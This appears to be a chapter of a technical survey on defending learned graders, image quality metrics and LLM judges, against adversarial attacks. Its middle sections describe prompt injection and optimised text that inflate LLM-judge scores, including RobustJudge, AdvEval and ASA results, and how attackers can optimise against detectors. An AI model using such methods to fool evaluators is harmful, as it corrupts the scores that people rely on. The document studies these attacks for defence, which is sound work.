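Adversarial training lost the least accuracy on clean images and did best against white-box attacks. DiffPure did slightly better against black-box attacks because it was more robust to one that changes square patches, which look unlike the noise used in training. Under black-box attacks, the metric was less accurate with random rotation than with no defence. If the attackers ignored the cleaning step, an adaptive attack that accounts for it would widen adversarial training's lead. Even the leading score, 0.60, is not far above guessing.

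Newer tests of purifiers also make it harder to mistake a weak attack for a strong one. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) examines purifiers for vision-language models that act on web pages. It scores each defence on the most damaging of several prepared attacks per page, and also runs an adaptive attack through the defence for 60 steps. The researchers extend this attack to 180 steps to see whether it was still improving, and check that accuracy does not rise when the attacker may make larger changes. A larger limit includes every change that a smaller one allows, so a rise would mean that the attack is missing damaging changes that exist.

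The same work has to clean images much larger than those in the 2024 benchmark. It runs most purifiers on overlapping tiles of 256 by 256 pixels, with a new tile starting every 224 pixels, and blends the tiles where they overlap. A single 4K video frame would need 170 tiles. The seams add a risk for quality metrics, because a metric may penalize an unattacked image for a faint edge between two tiles.

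## Detecting attacks and screening text before it is judged

With a reliable detector, a developer would need to clean only the suspicious inputs. For images, a detector can compare an input's score before and after a small transformation. For text, developers also look for improbable words, use a second model to detect manipulation, or change an answer's form before the judge receives it. All these detectors sometimes flag legitimate inputs, and when attacks are rare, most flags may be false.

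### Comparing scores before and after a change

Let T be a transformation that should hardly affect quality, such as mirroring the image. A consistency check computes

c(x) = f(x) − f(T(x))

and flags the image if c(x) exceeds a threshold τ. Many attacks depend on exact pixel values, so the transformation breaks them and the score falls. Suppose a photograph scores 60 and its mirror image 59. An attack raises the photograph's score to 90, but the mirrored version of the attacked image scores only 63. The difference is 1 point before the attack and 27 after it, so any threshold between the two separates the images.

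Feature squeezing applies this idea to image classifiers. It reduces the number of colours or smooths the picture, runs the classifier on the original and the simplified version, and flags the image if the predicted probabilities differ too much. Smoothing works less well for quality metrics because it also lowers the scores of images that haven't been attacked. A developer can subtract the average drop, but not the variation between images, since blurring lowers the score of a finely detailed photograph more than that of a photograph of a clear sky. Mirroring should therefore be a better check than blurring.

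To set the threshold, the developer can measure c(x) on unattacked images and choose the value that only 5% of them exceed. More transformations catch more attacks but also produce more false alarms. If three transformations each had an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, 14% of unattacked images would trigger at least one false alarm.

The check fails when the attack survives the transformation. If the mirrored version of the attacked photograph scored 88, the difference would be only 2 points. Colour filters survive mirroring in this way. An adaptive attacker can also search for such a change deliberately by solving

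maximise f(x′) subject to f(x′) − f(T(x′)) ≤ τ.

This is harder than fooling either version alone, since one perturbation has to raise both scores.

The check still limits what an undetected attacker can gain, because an image that passes can score at most τ points more than its transformed version. If the best possible attack on the transformed version reaches 75 and τ is 5, no unflagged image can score above 80. The check is therefore almost as strict as scoring the transformed version of every image, but honest entrants who pass keep their original scores. It offers little protection if the transformed version is also easy to attack, as mirrored images were in the 2024 benchmark.

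### How many flags are real

Suppose an organiser receives 10,000 inputs, of which 1% are attacks. A detector catches 90% of attacks and has a false-alarm rate of 5%. It flags 90 of the 100 attacked inputs and 495 of the 9,900 honest ones, so only 90 of its 585 flags, or about 15%, are real. In general, if p is the share of inputs that are attacked, r the share of attacks the detector catches, and a the false-alarm rate,

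share of flags that are real = pr / (pr + (1 − p)a).

Researchers often test detectors on equal numbers of attacked and honest inputs. On such a set, 95% of this detector's flags would be correct, which could badly mislead an organiser. If only 1% of inputs are attacked, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to 0.9% for half the flags to be correct. But if the prize is large enough that 30% of entrants cheat, 89% of the flags are correct even with a false-alarm rate of 5%.

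Requiring two detectors to agree would help if they made independent errors. At the rates in the example, they would jointly flag 81 attacks and about 25 honest inputs, so 77% of the flagged inputs would be attacks. But detectors that look for similar signs will probably make many of the same mistakes, so the improvement would be smaller.

### Looking for improbable text

A perplexity filter looks for text that a language model finds hard to predict. For a text of N tokens,

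perplexity = exp(−(1/N) · Σ log pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to token i after reading the tokens before it. If every token had a probability of 1 in 10, the perplexity would be 10. Attacks that choose tokens purely for their effect on the grader often produce odd sequences with a much higher perplexity.

A filter that checks the perplexity of a whole answer can miss a short attack. If an attacker adds ten tokens, each with a probability of 1 in 10,000, to a 200-token answer with a perplexity of 10, the perplexity of the whole answer rises only to about 14. Honest answers could easily differ from one another by more than that. A windowed filter calculates the perplexity of each short stretch and flags the answer if any stretch exceeds the threshold. A window containing just the ten added tokens would have a perplexity of 10,000. But each extra window adds a chance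 of a false alarm. With 21 windows and an independent false-alarm rate of 1% for each, the filter would flag 19% of honest answers.

Neither filter can do much about an attack written in fluent prose. In their survey, Al Masoud and colleagues report that perplexity detection reached an F1 score of 0.70 to 0.82 in Raina and colleagues' work on short added phrases. F1 combines precision and recall, and a perfect detector scores 1. According to the survey, Raina and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could optimise for a high grade and low perplexity together. The optimised insertions of Shi and colleagues were harder to detect, and perplexity filters and known-answer checks missed at least 70% of them. A known-answer check gives a model the suspicious text along with a simple task whose answer the developer knows, and flags the text if the model fails the task.

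### Changing how the judge receives an answer

Some defences process every answer in the same way, without trying to identify attacks. One is retokenization, which randomly splits some words into smaller tokens than usual. A rare word that the judge would normally read as two tokens might be split into five. The letters stay the same, but an attack that relies on a particular sequence of tokens may stop working. The unusual tokens can also make honest answers harder for the judge to read.

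Other defences change the judge's prompt. Delimiters mark where the answer starts and ends, so that the judge can treat everything between them as material to grade. The sandwich method repeats the grading task before and after the answer. A third method adds a warning that the answer may contain instructions, which the judge should ignore. All three are easy to add, but they depend on the judge following its developer's instructions over the attacker's.

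### The RobustJudge tests

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) compared these methods in *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)*, using a test framework called RobustJudge. The number of defences and models varies between versions of the paper, and the results below are from the version with 15 attacks, seven defences and 12 judges. Eight of the attacks follow fixed rules, such as adding an instruction or an unsupported claim about the answer's quality. The other seven search for changes that raise the score. The attacker can change the answer but not the judge's instructions, and cannot see a competing answer. The tests cover eight tasks in translation, summarisation, programming, mathematics, logic and factual knowledge.

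An attack may change an answer's quality as well as its score, and Li and colleagues try to correct for this. They subtract the change in an automatic quality estimate from the change in the judge's score, with both on a scale from 0 to 1, and count the attack as successful if the result is positive. For example, if a translation's score rises from 5 to 8 out of 10, a gain of 0.3, and its estimated quality rises by 0.1, the corrected gain is 0.2 and the attack counts as successful. For translations, the estimate comes from BLEURT, a trained model that compares the answer with a reference. BLEURT is also a grader, so unusual text may mislead it too.

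The table shows results for 30 translations. The judge in the main experiments was OpenChat-3.5, a small open model. The averages come from the paper's figures for each attack. The combined attack uses several of the fixed-rule methods together.

| Defence | Average success, 15 attacks | Success of the combined attack | Average change in score, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59% | 100% | +3.2 |
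| Retokenization | 17% | 100% | +0.7 |
| Delimiters | 61% | 97% | −2.2 |
| Sandwich | 63% | 100% | −2.0 |
| Warning | 61% | 100% | −2.5 |

By success rate, retokenization is the only one of the four defences that helps, and even it fails completely against the combined attack. The defences seem to rank differently by score change. With delimiters, attacked answers lost 2.2 points on average, but 61% of the attacks counted as successful because the estimated quality fell even further. With retokenization, the estimated quality rose by 0.44 on average. Splitting words seems unlikely to improve a translation, so the low success rate may partly reflect a problem with the quality estimate. The raw scores confirm that retokenization works against several simple attacks. Attacks that add a plain instruction raised the score by 3.4 points without a defence and lowered it by about half a point with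 retokenization.

Li and colleagues tested seven attacks that search for a higher score. These should be a stricter test than fixed rules, but the researchers limited the number of search steps to save computing time. Three of the seven succeeded at most 10% of the time against the undefended OpenChat-3.5. These low rates probably reflect the step limit more than the judge's robustness, since the optimised insertions of Shi and colleagues succeeded far more often.

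Judges were harder to fool when they compared two answers. The combined attack succeeded every time when OpenChat-3.5 scored a single translation, but in only 28% of cases when it compared the translation with a reference. Judges were generally more robust on tasks with definite answers, such as factual questions, than on translation or summarisation. Average success rates over seven attacks were fairly similar across judges, at 69% for JudgeLM-13B, which was trained specifically for judging, 71% for GPT-4o and 75% for DeepSeek-R1, which reasons step by step before it answers.

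### The detectors in RobustJudge

The remaining three defences flag suspicious answers, which the framework then leaves ungraded. Two use perplexity, and the third uses a language model to check whether the text tries to interfere with the evaluation. Li and colleagues report accuracy, precision and recall, which together determine the false-alarm rates in the table. The last column applies the formula for real flags to these figures.

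| Detector | Attacked answers flagged | Honest answers flagged | Real flags if 1% of inputs are attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity, whole answer | 53% | 57% | 0.9% |
| Perplexity, by window | 62% | 60% | 1.0% |
| Language model | 65% | 33% | 1.9% |

The perplexity filters were no better than chance. The simpler one flagged honest answers slightly more often than attacked ones, and a different threshold would mostly have traded missed attacks for false alarms. Both filters caught every answer in which the attack left almost no content, but neither caught any with a long irrelevant ending. A repetitive ending is easy for a language model to predict, so it may lower the perplexity of the whole answer.

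The language-model detector did better, but it still flagged a third of the honest translations. The test included only 30 honest translations, so the true rate could be from about 17% to 53%. Even at 17%, fewer than 4% of flagged inputs would be attacks if 1% of all inputs were. The detector also needs an extra model call for every answer, which Li and colleagues list as its main drawback.

The detector caught every answer with a garbled, optimised ending, but only 13% of those altered by AdvEval. AdvEval rewrites the answer itself until the judge's score differs as much as possible from another evaluator's, so the text need not contain an instruction that a detector could find. Without a defence, AdvEval succeeded in 87% of cases. If the detector misses successful and failed attacks equally often, about 75% of AdvEval's attempts would still succeed.

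### The effect of the prompt template

A judge's prompt template contains the instructions that surround every answer. Al Masoud and colleagues report that changing the template alone shifted robustness by up to 40 percentage points in the RobustJudge tests. The table gives average success rates for three attacks on translations, calculated from the paper's results.

| Judge | Plain template | Arena-Hard template | Google Vertex template | Optimised template |
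|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenChat-3.5 | 11% | 2% | 3% | 6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12% | 15% | 10% | 4% |
| Mistral-7B | 40% | 62% | 44% | 18% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14% | 1% | 43% | 1% |

For Llama, switching between two existing templates changed the average attack success rate by 42 points. One attack never succeeded with one template but succeeded 73% of the time with the other. No existing template was best for every judge. The Arena-Hard template protected OpenChat-3.5 and Llama almost completely but made Mistral more vulnerable than the plain template did. A developer who changes the judge should therefore test the template again.

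To find the optimised template, Li and colleagues divided existing templates into six parts, including the judge's role, the criteria and the output format. They changed one part at a time, kept the version that worked best, and repeated the process three times. The resulting template includes an instruction for the judge to write its own answer before comparing the submitted ones. The search used only OpenChat-3.5, one attack and Chinese-to-English translations, but the template also worked against two other attacks, on five other language pairs and with three other judges.

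Averaged across the four judges, attacks succeeded 7% of the time with the optimised template, compared with 19 to 25% with the existing ones. But on OpenChat-3.5, the judge used to develop it, the optimised template did worse than the Arena-Hard and Google Vertex templates according to Li and colleagues' table, although their text says it outperformed both. The attacks also stayed the same when the template changed, so an attacker who tuned the text to the new template might succeed more often.

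Li and colleagues also tested a commercial judge run by Alibaba. Standard attacks had almost no effect, which suggests that the service already had some protection. But combining two methods raised an irrelevant answer's score from 2 to 8 out of 10. The published comparison uses only one example, so it shows that an attack can succeed but not how often. The researchers told Alibaba about the problem before publishing.

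### Judging against a wrong reference

Image checks usually change something that should not affect the score. When a judge compares answers with a reference solution, the developer can instead change something that should affect the verdict. *Counterfactual Evaluation for Blind Attack Detection in LLM-based Evaluation Systems* (Liu, Kondo and colleagues, 2025) uses this test to detect blind attacks, which are submissions written without regard to the correct answer.

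The judge grades each submission twice, first with the true reference and then with a random false one. In one example, the question asks for the name of the singer Nana Mouskouri's backing group. The true reference is "The Athenians", and the false one is an unrelated word such as "Penguin". An honest answer should fail the second test. If the judge accepts the submission both times, its verdict does not depend on the reference, and the program can flag the submission as a likely attack.

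Liu and colleagues report that combining the two evaluations significantly improves detection, with little loss of ordinary performance on recent models. The method needs a second judge call, but a developer could avoid many of these calls by checking only the answers that passed the first test.

The check suits the content-free answers that Zhao and colleagues found, because these answers are not tied to any particular reference. But a judge may accept such an answer only some of the time. If it does so for 60% of references, testing with one false reference would expose 60% of the successful attacks. Testing with three would expose 94%, if the judge's verdicts were independent.

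The check can raise a false alarm when the judge knows the subject. If the submission correctly names The Athenians, a well-informed judge might accept it and ignore the false reference, "Penguin", as an obvious mistake. The check can also miss an attack that persuades the judge to treat a specific wrong answer as equivalent to the true reference, because the same argument may fail with the false one. It also requires a reference that a program can replace, which essays and open-ended advice rarely have.

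### Combining filters or judges

Using several filters together should help if each misses different attacks. In the doctoral thesis *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, Maloyan (2026) tests this with a black-box attack called ASA. ASA keeps 50 candidate texts and runs for 20 rounds, changing words or rephrasing passages and selecting the most successful candidates in each round, which takes about 1,000 queries to the judge. An attack succeeds if it moves the judge's score by at least two points or changes which of two answers the judge prefers.

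With no defence, ASA succeeded in 73.8% of cases against Gemma-3-4B, the most vulnerable of five judges. The table shows how often ASA succeeded against each defence.

| Defence | Attacks that still succeeded |
|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | 58.4% |
| Filter for instructions | 63.7% |
| Content moderation | 67.5% |
| All three filters | 42.1% |
| Committee of three judges | 39.4% |
| Committee of five judges | 26.8% |
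| Committee of seven judges | 19.3% |

With all three filters in place, 42.1% of attacks changed the verdict (95% confidence interval about 35 to 49%). If the undefended rate was 73.8% and the filters worked independently, 46% of attacks should get through, so the combination did about as well as the individual results predict. ASA succeeded against Claude 3 Opus in 42.9% of cases without any of these defences, so using a better judge gave roughly as much protection as the three filters.

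Maloyan distinguishes attacks that give the judge an instruction from those that influence it through the content of the answer. Filters can recognise typical commands in the first group, but attacks in the second contain little that a filter could detect. For the second group, the thesis recommends another consistency check, comparing the verdicts of several judges. The judges decide by majority vote, and if too few agree, the answer is sent to a person.

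Voting alone does not explain the committee's success. If an attack succeeded against each of seven judges independently 45% of the time, it would still win the majority vote in 39% of cases. According to Maloyan, the committee succeeds because an attack tuned to one judge works less well on judges from other model families. ASA attacks transferred between open models in about 50 to 63% of cases. An attacker who optimised against the whole committee could probably succeed more than 19.3% of the time, though they would need many more queries. The organiser also pays for seven judge calls per answer.

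The results come from 2025 experiments by Maloyan and Namiot, which Al Masoud and colleagues summarise. The table gives no false-alarm rates, so it does not show how many honest answers the three filters would block.

Maloyan also analysed a 2024 contest in which entrants tried to extract a secret from language models protected by instructions, a program and a second model. In a controlled experiment, these layers reduced the attacks' success rate from about 90% to between 15 and 25%, but no combination of filters stopped all four types of attack. Three types disguised the form of the request, and a program could counter them by converting the text to a standard form before filtering. The fourth presented the request as part of a legitimate task, such as debugging. To counter this type, Maloyan recommends keeping the system's instructions strictly separate from the user's text.

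### What to do with a flagged input

Rejecting every flagged input is simple but unfair if attacks are rare. In the earlier example, it would reject 495 honest entrants to stop 90 attackers, and ten attackers would still get through. Leaving flagged answers out of the average, instead of counting them as failures, can inflate the score. Suppose a language model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly. If its developer can make the detector flag 20 of the 40 wrong answers, the reported accuracy rises from 60% to 75%.

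Purifying a flagged image is milder than disqualifying it. A falsely flagged entrant loses a few points instead of the whole entry, but even that can affect a close contest, because most competing images are not cleaned. The organiser could clean the closest competitors' images too before comparing them. For text, the organiser can similarly grade a flagged answer again with retokenization, a different template or a committee. These methods take more computation than a single judge, but only flagged answers need them.

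Human review is the most reliable option if people can judge the answers themselves. Reviewing the 585 flagged inputs at two minutes each would take about 20 hours, compared with 333 hours for all 10,000. Reviewers should grade the quality of each input and look for signs of an attack, since honest answers can contain strange text and some attacks look ordinary. They should also check a random sample of unflagged inputs to estimate how many attacks the detector misses.

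If a website rejects suspicious answers immediately, an attacker can revise an answer until it passes. If a detector catches 90% of attacks and each attempt is independent, the attacker has a 65% chance of getting at least one of ten versions through. An organiser can make this harder by limiting submissions and delaying results. A limit of ten submissions would also rule out a direct ASA attack, which uses 1,000 queries, although the attacker could run the search on their own model and hope that the result transfers.

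### Testing against an attacker who knows the detector

A detector is one more function that an attacker can optimise against. If s(x′) is the detector's measure of suspicion, the attacker can look for an input that solves

maximise f(x′) − λ · s(x′),

where λ determines how much score they are willing to give up to avoid detection. For a perplexity filter, s is the perplexity, and the search favours fluent text. For a language-model detector, s could be the probability that it flags the answer. Retokenization is random, so the attacker would look for text that works on average across many ways of splitting the words.

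ASA's objective already includes a similar term. It weights success against the judge at 0.8 and similarity to the original prompt at 0.2, and the similarity term makes the attack less conspicuous. The objective has no term for the filters' decisions, so 42.1% may understate what an attacker could achieve by optimising against the filters too. The RobustJudge attacks also target the judge, and the defences are applied afterwards.

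A fair test would give the attacker access to the detector, or at least to its decisions, and count only the inputs that pass the detector and get a wrong verdict from the grader. Detection rates alone can mislead in either direction. A detector that catches 90 of 100 attacks has prevented nothing if the ten it misses are the only ones that work. Another might catch only half of them and still protect the grader from that set of attacks, if that half includes every attack that would have changed the verdict.

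## Whether restoring the score restores the quality judgement

A defence can try to recover the score the grader gave before the attack, match the rating people would give the attacked input, or rank several inputs correctly. Recovering the original score is the easiest to measure because it needs no human raters. A developer who wants to know which of ten encoders produces the best pictures needs a correct ranking.

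A defence that restored every pre-attack score exactly would also restore the grader's original ranking, including its mistakes. A grader whose scores matched the current human rating of every input would rank them all correctly. But real defences only come close on average, and coming close on average to the pre-attack scores, the human ratings or the correct ranking does not guarantee coming close to either of the others. Pre-attack scores also differ from current human ratings whenever the attack leaves visible noise or the grader was wrong to begin with. For example, if a metric originally gave 70 to a photograph that people rate at 50, a defence that restored the score perfectly would return it to 70.

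### Five images and three defences

Suppose people rate five images at 80, 65, 50, 35 and 20, and a metric gives them the same scores before an attack. The attack is too faint to see, so the human ratings still hold. The table shows the metric's scores for the attacked images under three hypothetical defences.

| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 | Image 5 | Average distance | SROCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
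| Human ratings and clean scores | 80 | 65 | 50 | 35 | 20 | – | – |
| Scrambling defence | 48 | 52 | 50 | 51 | 49 | 18 | −0.1 |
| Offset defence | 98 | 83 | 68 | 53 | 38 | 18 | 1 |
| Constant defence | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 18 | undefined |

The three defences are equally good when judged by their average distance from the original scores, which is 18 points for each, but they differ in how they order the images. The scrambling defence misses the original scores by 32, 13, 0, 16 and 29 points and ranks the best image last. The offset defence adds 18 points to every image and preserves their order. The constant defence always returns 50, so no attack can change its score, but it doesn't rank the images and its rank correlation is therefore undefined.

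Squaring the errors before averaging does not solve the problem. The root-mean-square errors are 21.4, 18.0 and 21.2, so the offset defence looks best, but it would look worse than the constant defence if the offset were 25 points.

The order depends on how much the shifts differ from one image to the next. Let sᵢ be the clean score of image i and eᵢ the shift that remains after the defence. If image i scored higher than image j before the attack, their order reverses when

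eⱼ − eᵢ > sᵢ − sⱼ.

Two images keep their order if their scores shift by the same amount in the same direction. They also keep it, whatever the directions, if each shift is less than half the gap between their scores. If no score shifts by more than 10 points, images more than 20 points apart keep their order, but two encoders two points apart can easily swap places. If 10 points is only the average shift, even images more than 20 points apart may swap, because some individual shifts may be much larger.

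In tests by Shumitskaya and colleagues, plain median smoothing at the highest noise level was nearly as uninformative about quality as a defence that always returns the same score. Its scores for unattacked photographs had a rank correlation of −0.04 with human ratings.

### Score shift and order in the 2024 benchmark

Gushchin and colleagues report score shift and rank correlation for 17 purification methods. The table shows the results for seven of these methods, averaged over seven metrics and the attacks. The correlation is between the scores of the purified attacked images and the human ratings of the originals.

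| Method (2024) | Shift, attacker unaware | SROCC, attacker unaware | Shift, adaptive attacker | SROCC, adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 60.3% | 0.453 | – | – |
| Gaussian blur | 18.3% | 0.347 | 49.2% | 0.278 |
| DiffPure | 17.5% | 0.549 | 27.6% | 0.466 |
| Random noise | 16.8% | 0.693 | 55.7% | 0.567 |
| Crop | 16.0% | 0.575 | 22.2% | 0.441 |
| Differentiable JPEG | 11.9% | 0.703 | 32.4% | 0.651 |
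| Rotation | 10.7% | 0.582 | 19.2% | 0.502 |
| JPEG | 10.6% | 0.718 | – | – |

Gaussian blur brought the scores much closer to their original values but left them in a worse order than no defence did. Median blur, upscaling and unsharp masking also reduced the average shift but lowered the correlation. The results varied by about 0.2 across metrics and attacks, with or without blur, so blur may still help a particular metric.

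Rotation and JPEG compression leave scores shifted by almost the same amount, but JPEG preserves their order much better. One likely reason is that rotation uses a random angle, which gives each image a different error, whereas compression at a fixed setting may change the scores more evenly. Random noise shifts scores about as much as blur does but has twice the correlation, probably because it lowers most scores by similar amounts and so changes their order little.

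Against an adaptive attacker, rotation has the smallest score shift, but differentiable JPEG has the highest rank correlation. Random noise has the second-highest rank correlation, although its score shift is almost three times that of rotation. Rank correlation fell for all 15 methods with an adaptive result in the table by Gushchin and colleagues, although the paper's text says that adaptive attacks did not affect rank correlation in the way they affected score shift.

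The rank correlation between the methods' rankings by score shift and by order, calculated from the benchmark's table, is 0.66 for all 17 methods and 0.49 for the 15 with adaptive results. A small shift is therefore a useful hint, but a developer who chose a defence by shift alone could easily miss the best one for ranking. The benchmark's recommendations also change with the measure. Gushchin and colleagues name DISCO and DiffPure as the best defences by shift against cleaned originals, and Real-ESRGAN, MPRNet, DISCO and random noise as the best by order.

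Without a defence or an attack, the correlation is 0.748. DiffPure lowers it to 0.566 on clean images, and the attacks lower it only a little further, to 0.549. DiffPure therefore removes nearly all of the attack's effect on the order but causes most of the loss itself. With Gaussian blur, the correlation falls to 0.569 on clean images and to 0.347 under attack, so blur both disrupts the order and leaves it vulnerable to attack.

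The table shows adjustable methods at the setting with the best correlation under attack, so a developer who selected the setting with the smallest shift could get a worse order than the table shows.

The certified methods show the same disagreement, though they were tested on only ten images per attack. Denoised median smoothing left a score shift five times as large as plain voting did, but it ranked the images better.

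### The order after gradient-norm training

Gradient-norm training directly addresses the first target because it penalises any change from the metric's own clean score. Liu and colleagues also measured its effect on the other two. The table gives results under a one-step white-box attack, without and then with the penalty. Both errors are root-mean-square values on a 100-point scale. The last column is calculated from Kendall's coefficient, which compares the numbers of correctly and incorrectly ordered pairs.

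| Metric | Error against pre-attack scores | Error against human ratings | SROCC with human ratings | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HyperIQA | 19.2 → 7.9 | 25.7 → 16.8 | 0.021 → 0.810 | 51% → 81% |
| DBCNN | 32.8 → 19.1 | 36.8 → 24.7 | −0.318 → 0.200 | 43% → 57% |
| LinearityIQA | 48.1 → 37.0 | 50.8 → 40.1 | −0.375 → −0.347 | 40% → 41% |
| MANIQA | 15.5 → 6.6 | 24.9 → 25.7 | 0.417 → 0.772 | 65% → 79% |

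The penalty removes almost a quarter of LinearityIQA's error relative to pre-attack scores but hardly improves its ranking of images. When comparing two images, LinearityIQA is still less accurate than chance. For HyperIQA, the penalty restores most of the ranking.

The difference arises because the attack raises the scores of images the metric scored at 50 or below and lowers all others. If two images have clean scores of 70 and 30, a 48-point shift changes them to 22 and 78, and a 37-point shift changes them to 33 and 67. Both shifts reverse the order. The order stays correct only if the shifts are below 20 points, half the gap between the clean scores. With HyperIQA's 7.9-point shift, the scores would be about 62 and 38.

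LinearityIQA's rank correlation is not far from −0.5 with or without the penalty. A large set would have a correlation of −0.5 if its better half traded places with its worse half and each half kept its internal order.

Liu and colleagues also trained DBCNN with different step sizes for estimating the gradient. Steps of 0.01 and 1 left similar errors against pre-attack scores (19.1 and 18.8 points), but the rank correlation on attacked images was 0.20 with a step of 0.01 and −0.44 with a step of 1. They say they know of no theoretical link between the penalty and rank correlation, and they suggest future work on metrics whose ranking of images is robust.

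With the penalty, MANIQA's scores stay closer to their original values and it ranks images better, but its error against human ratings grows slightly. Before any attack, MANIQA without the penalty ranked the images well, with a correlation of 0.876, but its scores were 26.1 points from the human ratings. The one-step attack reduced this error to 24.9 points while the correlation fell to 0.417. An attack transferred from another network reduced the error to 18.4 points. Judged only by this error, both attacks would appear to have improved the metric.

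### Attacks on the order itself

Some attacks are designed to change the ranking directly. In *Beyond Score Changes*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2024) first choose a target score for every image in a set, so that the targets are far from the original scores and in a very different order. They then change each pixel value by at most 0.005, on a scale from 0 to 1, to bring each image's score close to its target.

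They compared their attack with others on the 232 test images of a photograph collection. On MANIQA, their attack and the perceptual attack used by Liu and colleagues both shifted scores by 29.8 points on average. After the perceptual attack, the rank correlation with human ratings was 0.14, and images had moved 71 places on average. After their own attack, the correlation was −0.44, and images had moved 110 places. A random shuffle of 232 images would move each image about 77 places on average, and a complete reversal would move each 116.

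The attack has to keep its target scores well apart, because tiny errors determine the ranking when scores are very close together. Yang and colleagues give an example with three images that originally score 3, 2 and 1. Their targets are 4.99, 5.00 and 5.01, which would reverse the order. If the images actually reach 5.00, 4.99 and 4.98, every score is within 0.03 of its target, but the original order is back. A defence that squeezes all scores into a narrow band, as the scrambling defence does, has the same weakness even if every remaining shift is small.

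*Exploring Vulnerabilities of No-Reference Image Quality Assessment Models* (2024) pursues a similar goal with a black-box attack. The attack splits a set of images by their original scores, then alters them to lower the scores of the better half and raise those of the worse half. It keeps each change below the estimated level at which viewers would notice it.

The attacks in the 2024 benchmark all raise scores. They change the ranking only because some images gain more than others, so a high rank correlation on this benchmark does not show that a defence could withstand an attack designed to reverse the ranking. The attacker would need to control many images, which is more plausible for a seller flooding an image search than for a single contestant.

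### One cheating entrant among honest ones

A test that attacks every image can hide the harm done when only one entrant cheats. In the five-image example, the 18-point offset did not change the ranking because every image received it. If only the second-best image keeps that gain, its score rises from 65 to 83, and it wrongly ranks above the best image, which scores 80.

The same kind of test can also exaggerate the harm. If an attack raises the scores of 1,000 images by unequal amounts, the correlation falls partly because attacked images overtake one another. The other 999 would keep their relative order if only one image were attacked.

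A more realistic test would leave the other images alone and count the places that a single attacked image gains. For image i, this is the number of honest images j with

f(P(xᵢ)) < f(P(xⱼ)) < f(P(x′ᵢ)),

where P is the cleaning step. If honest scores lie half a point apart, a gain of just over three points that survives the defence is worth six places. The 2024 benchmark scored cleaned originals as well as cleaned attacked images, so its data would allow this calculation without any new attacks. Averaging over many images would show the typical advantage of cheating, and the largest gain would show the worst case.

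Attacking every input is the right test when one process has shaped them all. For example, an encoder tuned to a metric affects all of its frames, and a language model that has learned to exploit a reward model may do so in every answer. Even then, comparing such a system with an untuned competitor requires including unattacked inputs in the same list.

### Agreement with people and with the grader's own scores

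Rank correlation can also mislead when researchers calculate it against the grader's own clean scores. Gushchin and colleagues' purification study compared LinearityIQA's scores before the attack with its scores after cleaning. DiffPure with unsharp masking had the highest rank correlation of the 16 methods (0.750), and plain DiffPure came second (0.746). In the 2024 benchmark, which used human ratings, plain DiffPure had the lowest correlation of all on clean images. The two studies used different images and metrics, which may explain part of the difference.

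Rotation is a similar case. In the purification study, LinearityIQA's scores for clean images after rotation or cropping correlated with its original scores at up to 0.97. In the benchmark, though, rotation lowered average agreement with people on clean images from 0.748 to 0.667.

The first correlation sets only loose limits on the second. If a metric's clean scores have a correlation of a with human ratings, and its defended scores have a correlation of b with its clean scores, the correlation between defended scores and human ratings lies between

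ab − √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)) and ab + √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)).

This also holds for rank correlations, because SROCC is an ordinary correlation calculated on ranks. With a = 0.75 and b = 0.90, the limits are 0.39 and 0.96. A defence whose ranking has a correlation of 0.90 with the metric's own ranking could therefore be much worse or much better than the undefended metric.

Liu and colleagues report that, under the transferred attack, the penalty raised HyperIQA's correlation with its own clean scores from 0.892 to 0.922, while its correlation with human ratings fell from 0.808 to 0.802. The drop is too small to mean much, but it shows that a metric can become more consistent without agreeing better with human ratings.

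*Robustness as Architecture* reports correlations on clean images and score gains under attack. A metric could have a high correlation and small gains but still rank attacked images badly if those gains differ from image to image.

*BiRQA* measures more directly how attacks affect the ranking of images. It reports rank correlation on KADID-10k under a one-step attack with limits from 2/255 to 10/255. With its variant of adversarial training, the correlation fell much less steeply for all three full-reference metrics tested. On image pairs where people had chosen the better image, this variant beat two other forms of adversarial training by 0.02 to 0.10 in accuracy.

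### How people see attacked images

All these correlations use ratings of the original images. In discussing adversarial training, Gushchin and colleagues call such ratings inaccurate for attacked images, but their benchmark uses them to calculate the correlation under attack. If an attack leaves visible noise in some images and none in others, a metric that correctly gives the noisy ones lower scores will correlate less with the original ratings.

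One solution is to use only attacks that viewers cannot see. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Perceptual Attacks of No-Reference Image Quality Models with Human-in-the-Loop*, tested this with 15 viewers. They attacked four metrics on 12 images, limiting the visible change with each of four full-reference measures, and made 32 versions of different strength for every combination. The viewers saw an original and an attacked version for one second each, in random order, and said whether the two looked different. An attacked version passed if viewers failed to tell it from the original 75% of the time. Of the versions that passed, Zhang and colleagues kept the one with the largest change in score.

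The attacks still worked against all four metrics on the resulting 192 images. The rank correlation with human ratings, measured on the originals and their attacked versions together, fell from at least 0.9 to between −0.18 and 0.24. Almost all pixel changes were smaller than 4/255. Viewers could not reliably see the changes, so the original ratings were a reasonable standard and the pre-attack score was a reasonable target for a defence.

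Liu and colleagues assume that an attack leaves the human rating unchanged if the SSIM stays above 0.9. This is doubtful because full-reference metrics such as SSIM cannot guarantee that a change is invisible. Two images at the same measured distance from an original may differ greatly in quality. Even with a limit of 8/255, an attack on the metric BRISQUE left visible noise around the objects in a photograph. When Zhang and colleagues removed the limit and maximised each metric's score, all four metrics gave higher scores to images with annoying distortions.

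Yang and colleagues report that viewers could easily see the changes made by three of the comparison attacks, two of which add a universal pattern. They still used the original ratings to calculate the correlations for these attacks, so the results may overstate how badly the metrics judged the altered images.

Researchers in other fields have collected new ratings of attacked images. In *Perception Improvement for Free* (2020), a study of attacks on image classifiers, ten volunteers rated 50 images from each attack on a scale from 1 to 5, with the clean image shown beside each one. The study averages the ratings for each attack, which is enough to compare attacks but not to check a metric's score for a single image.

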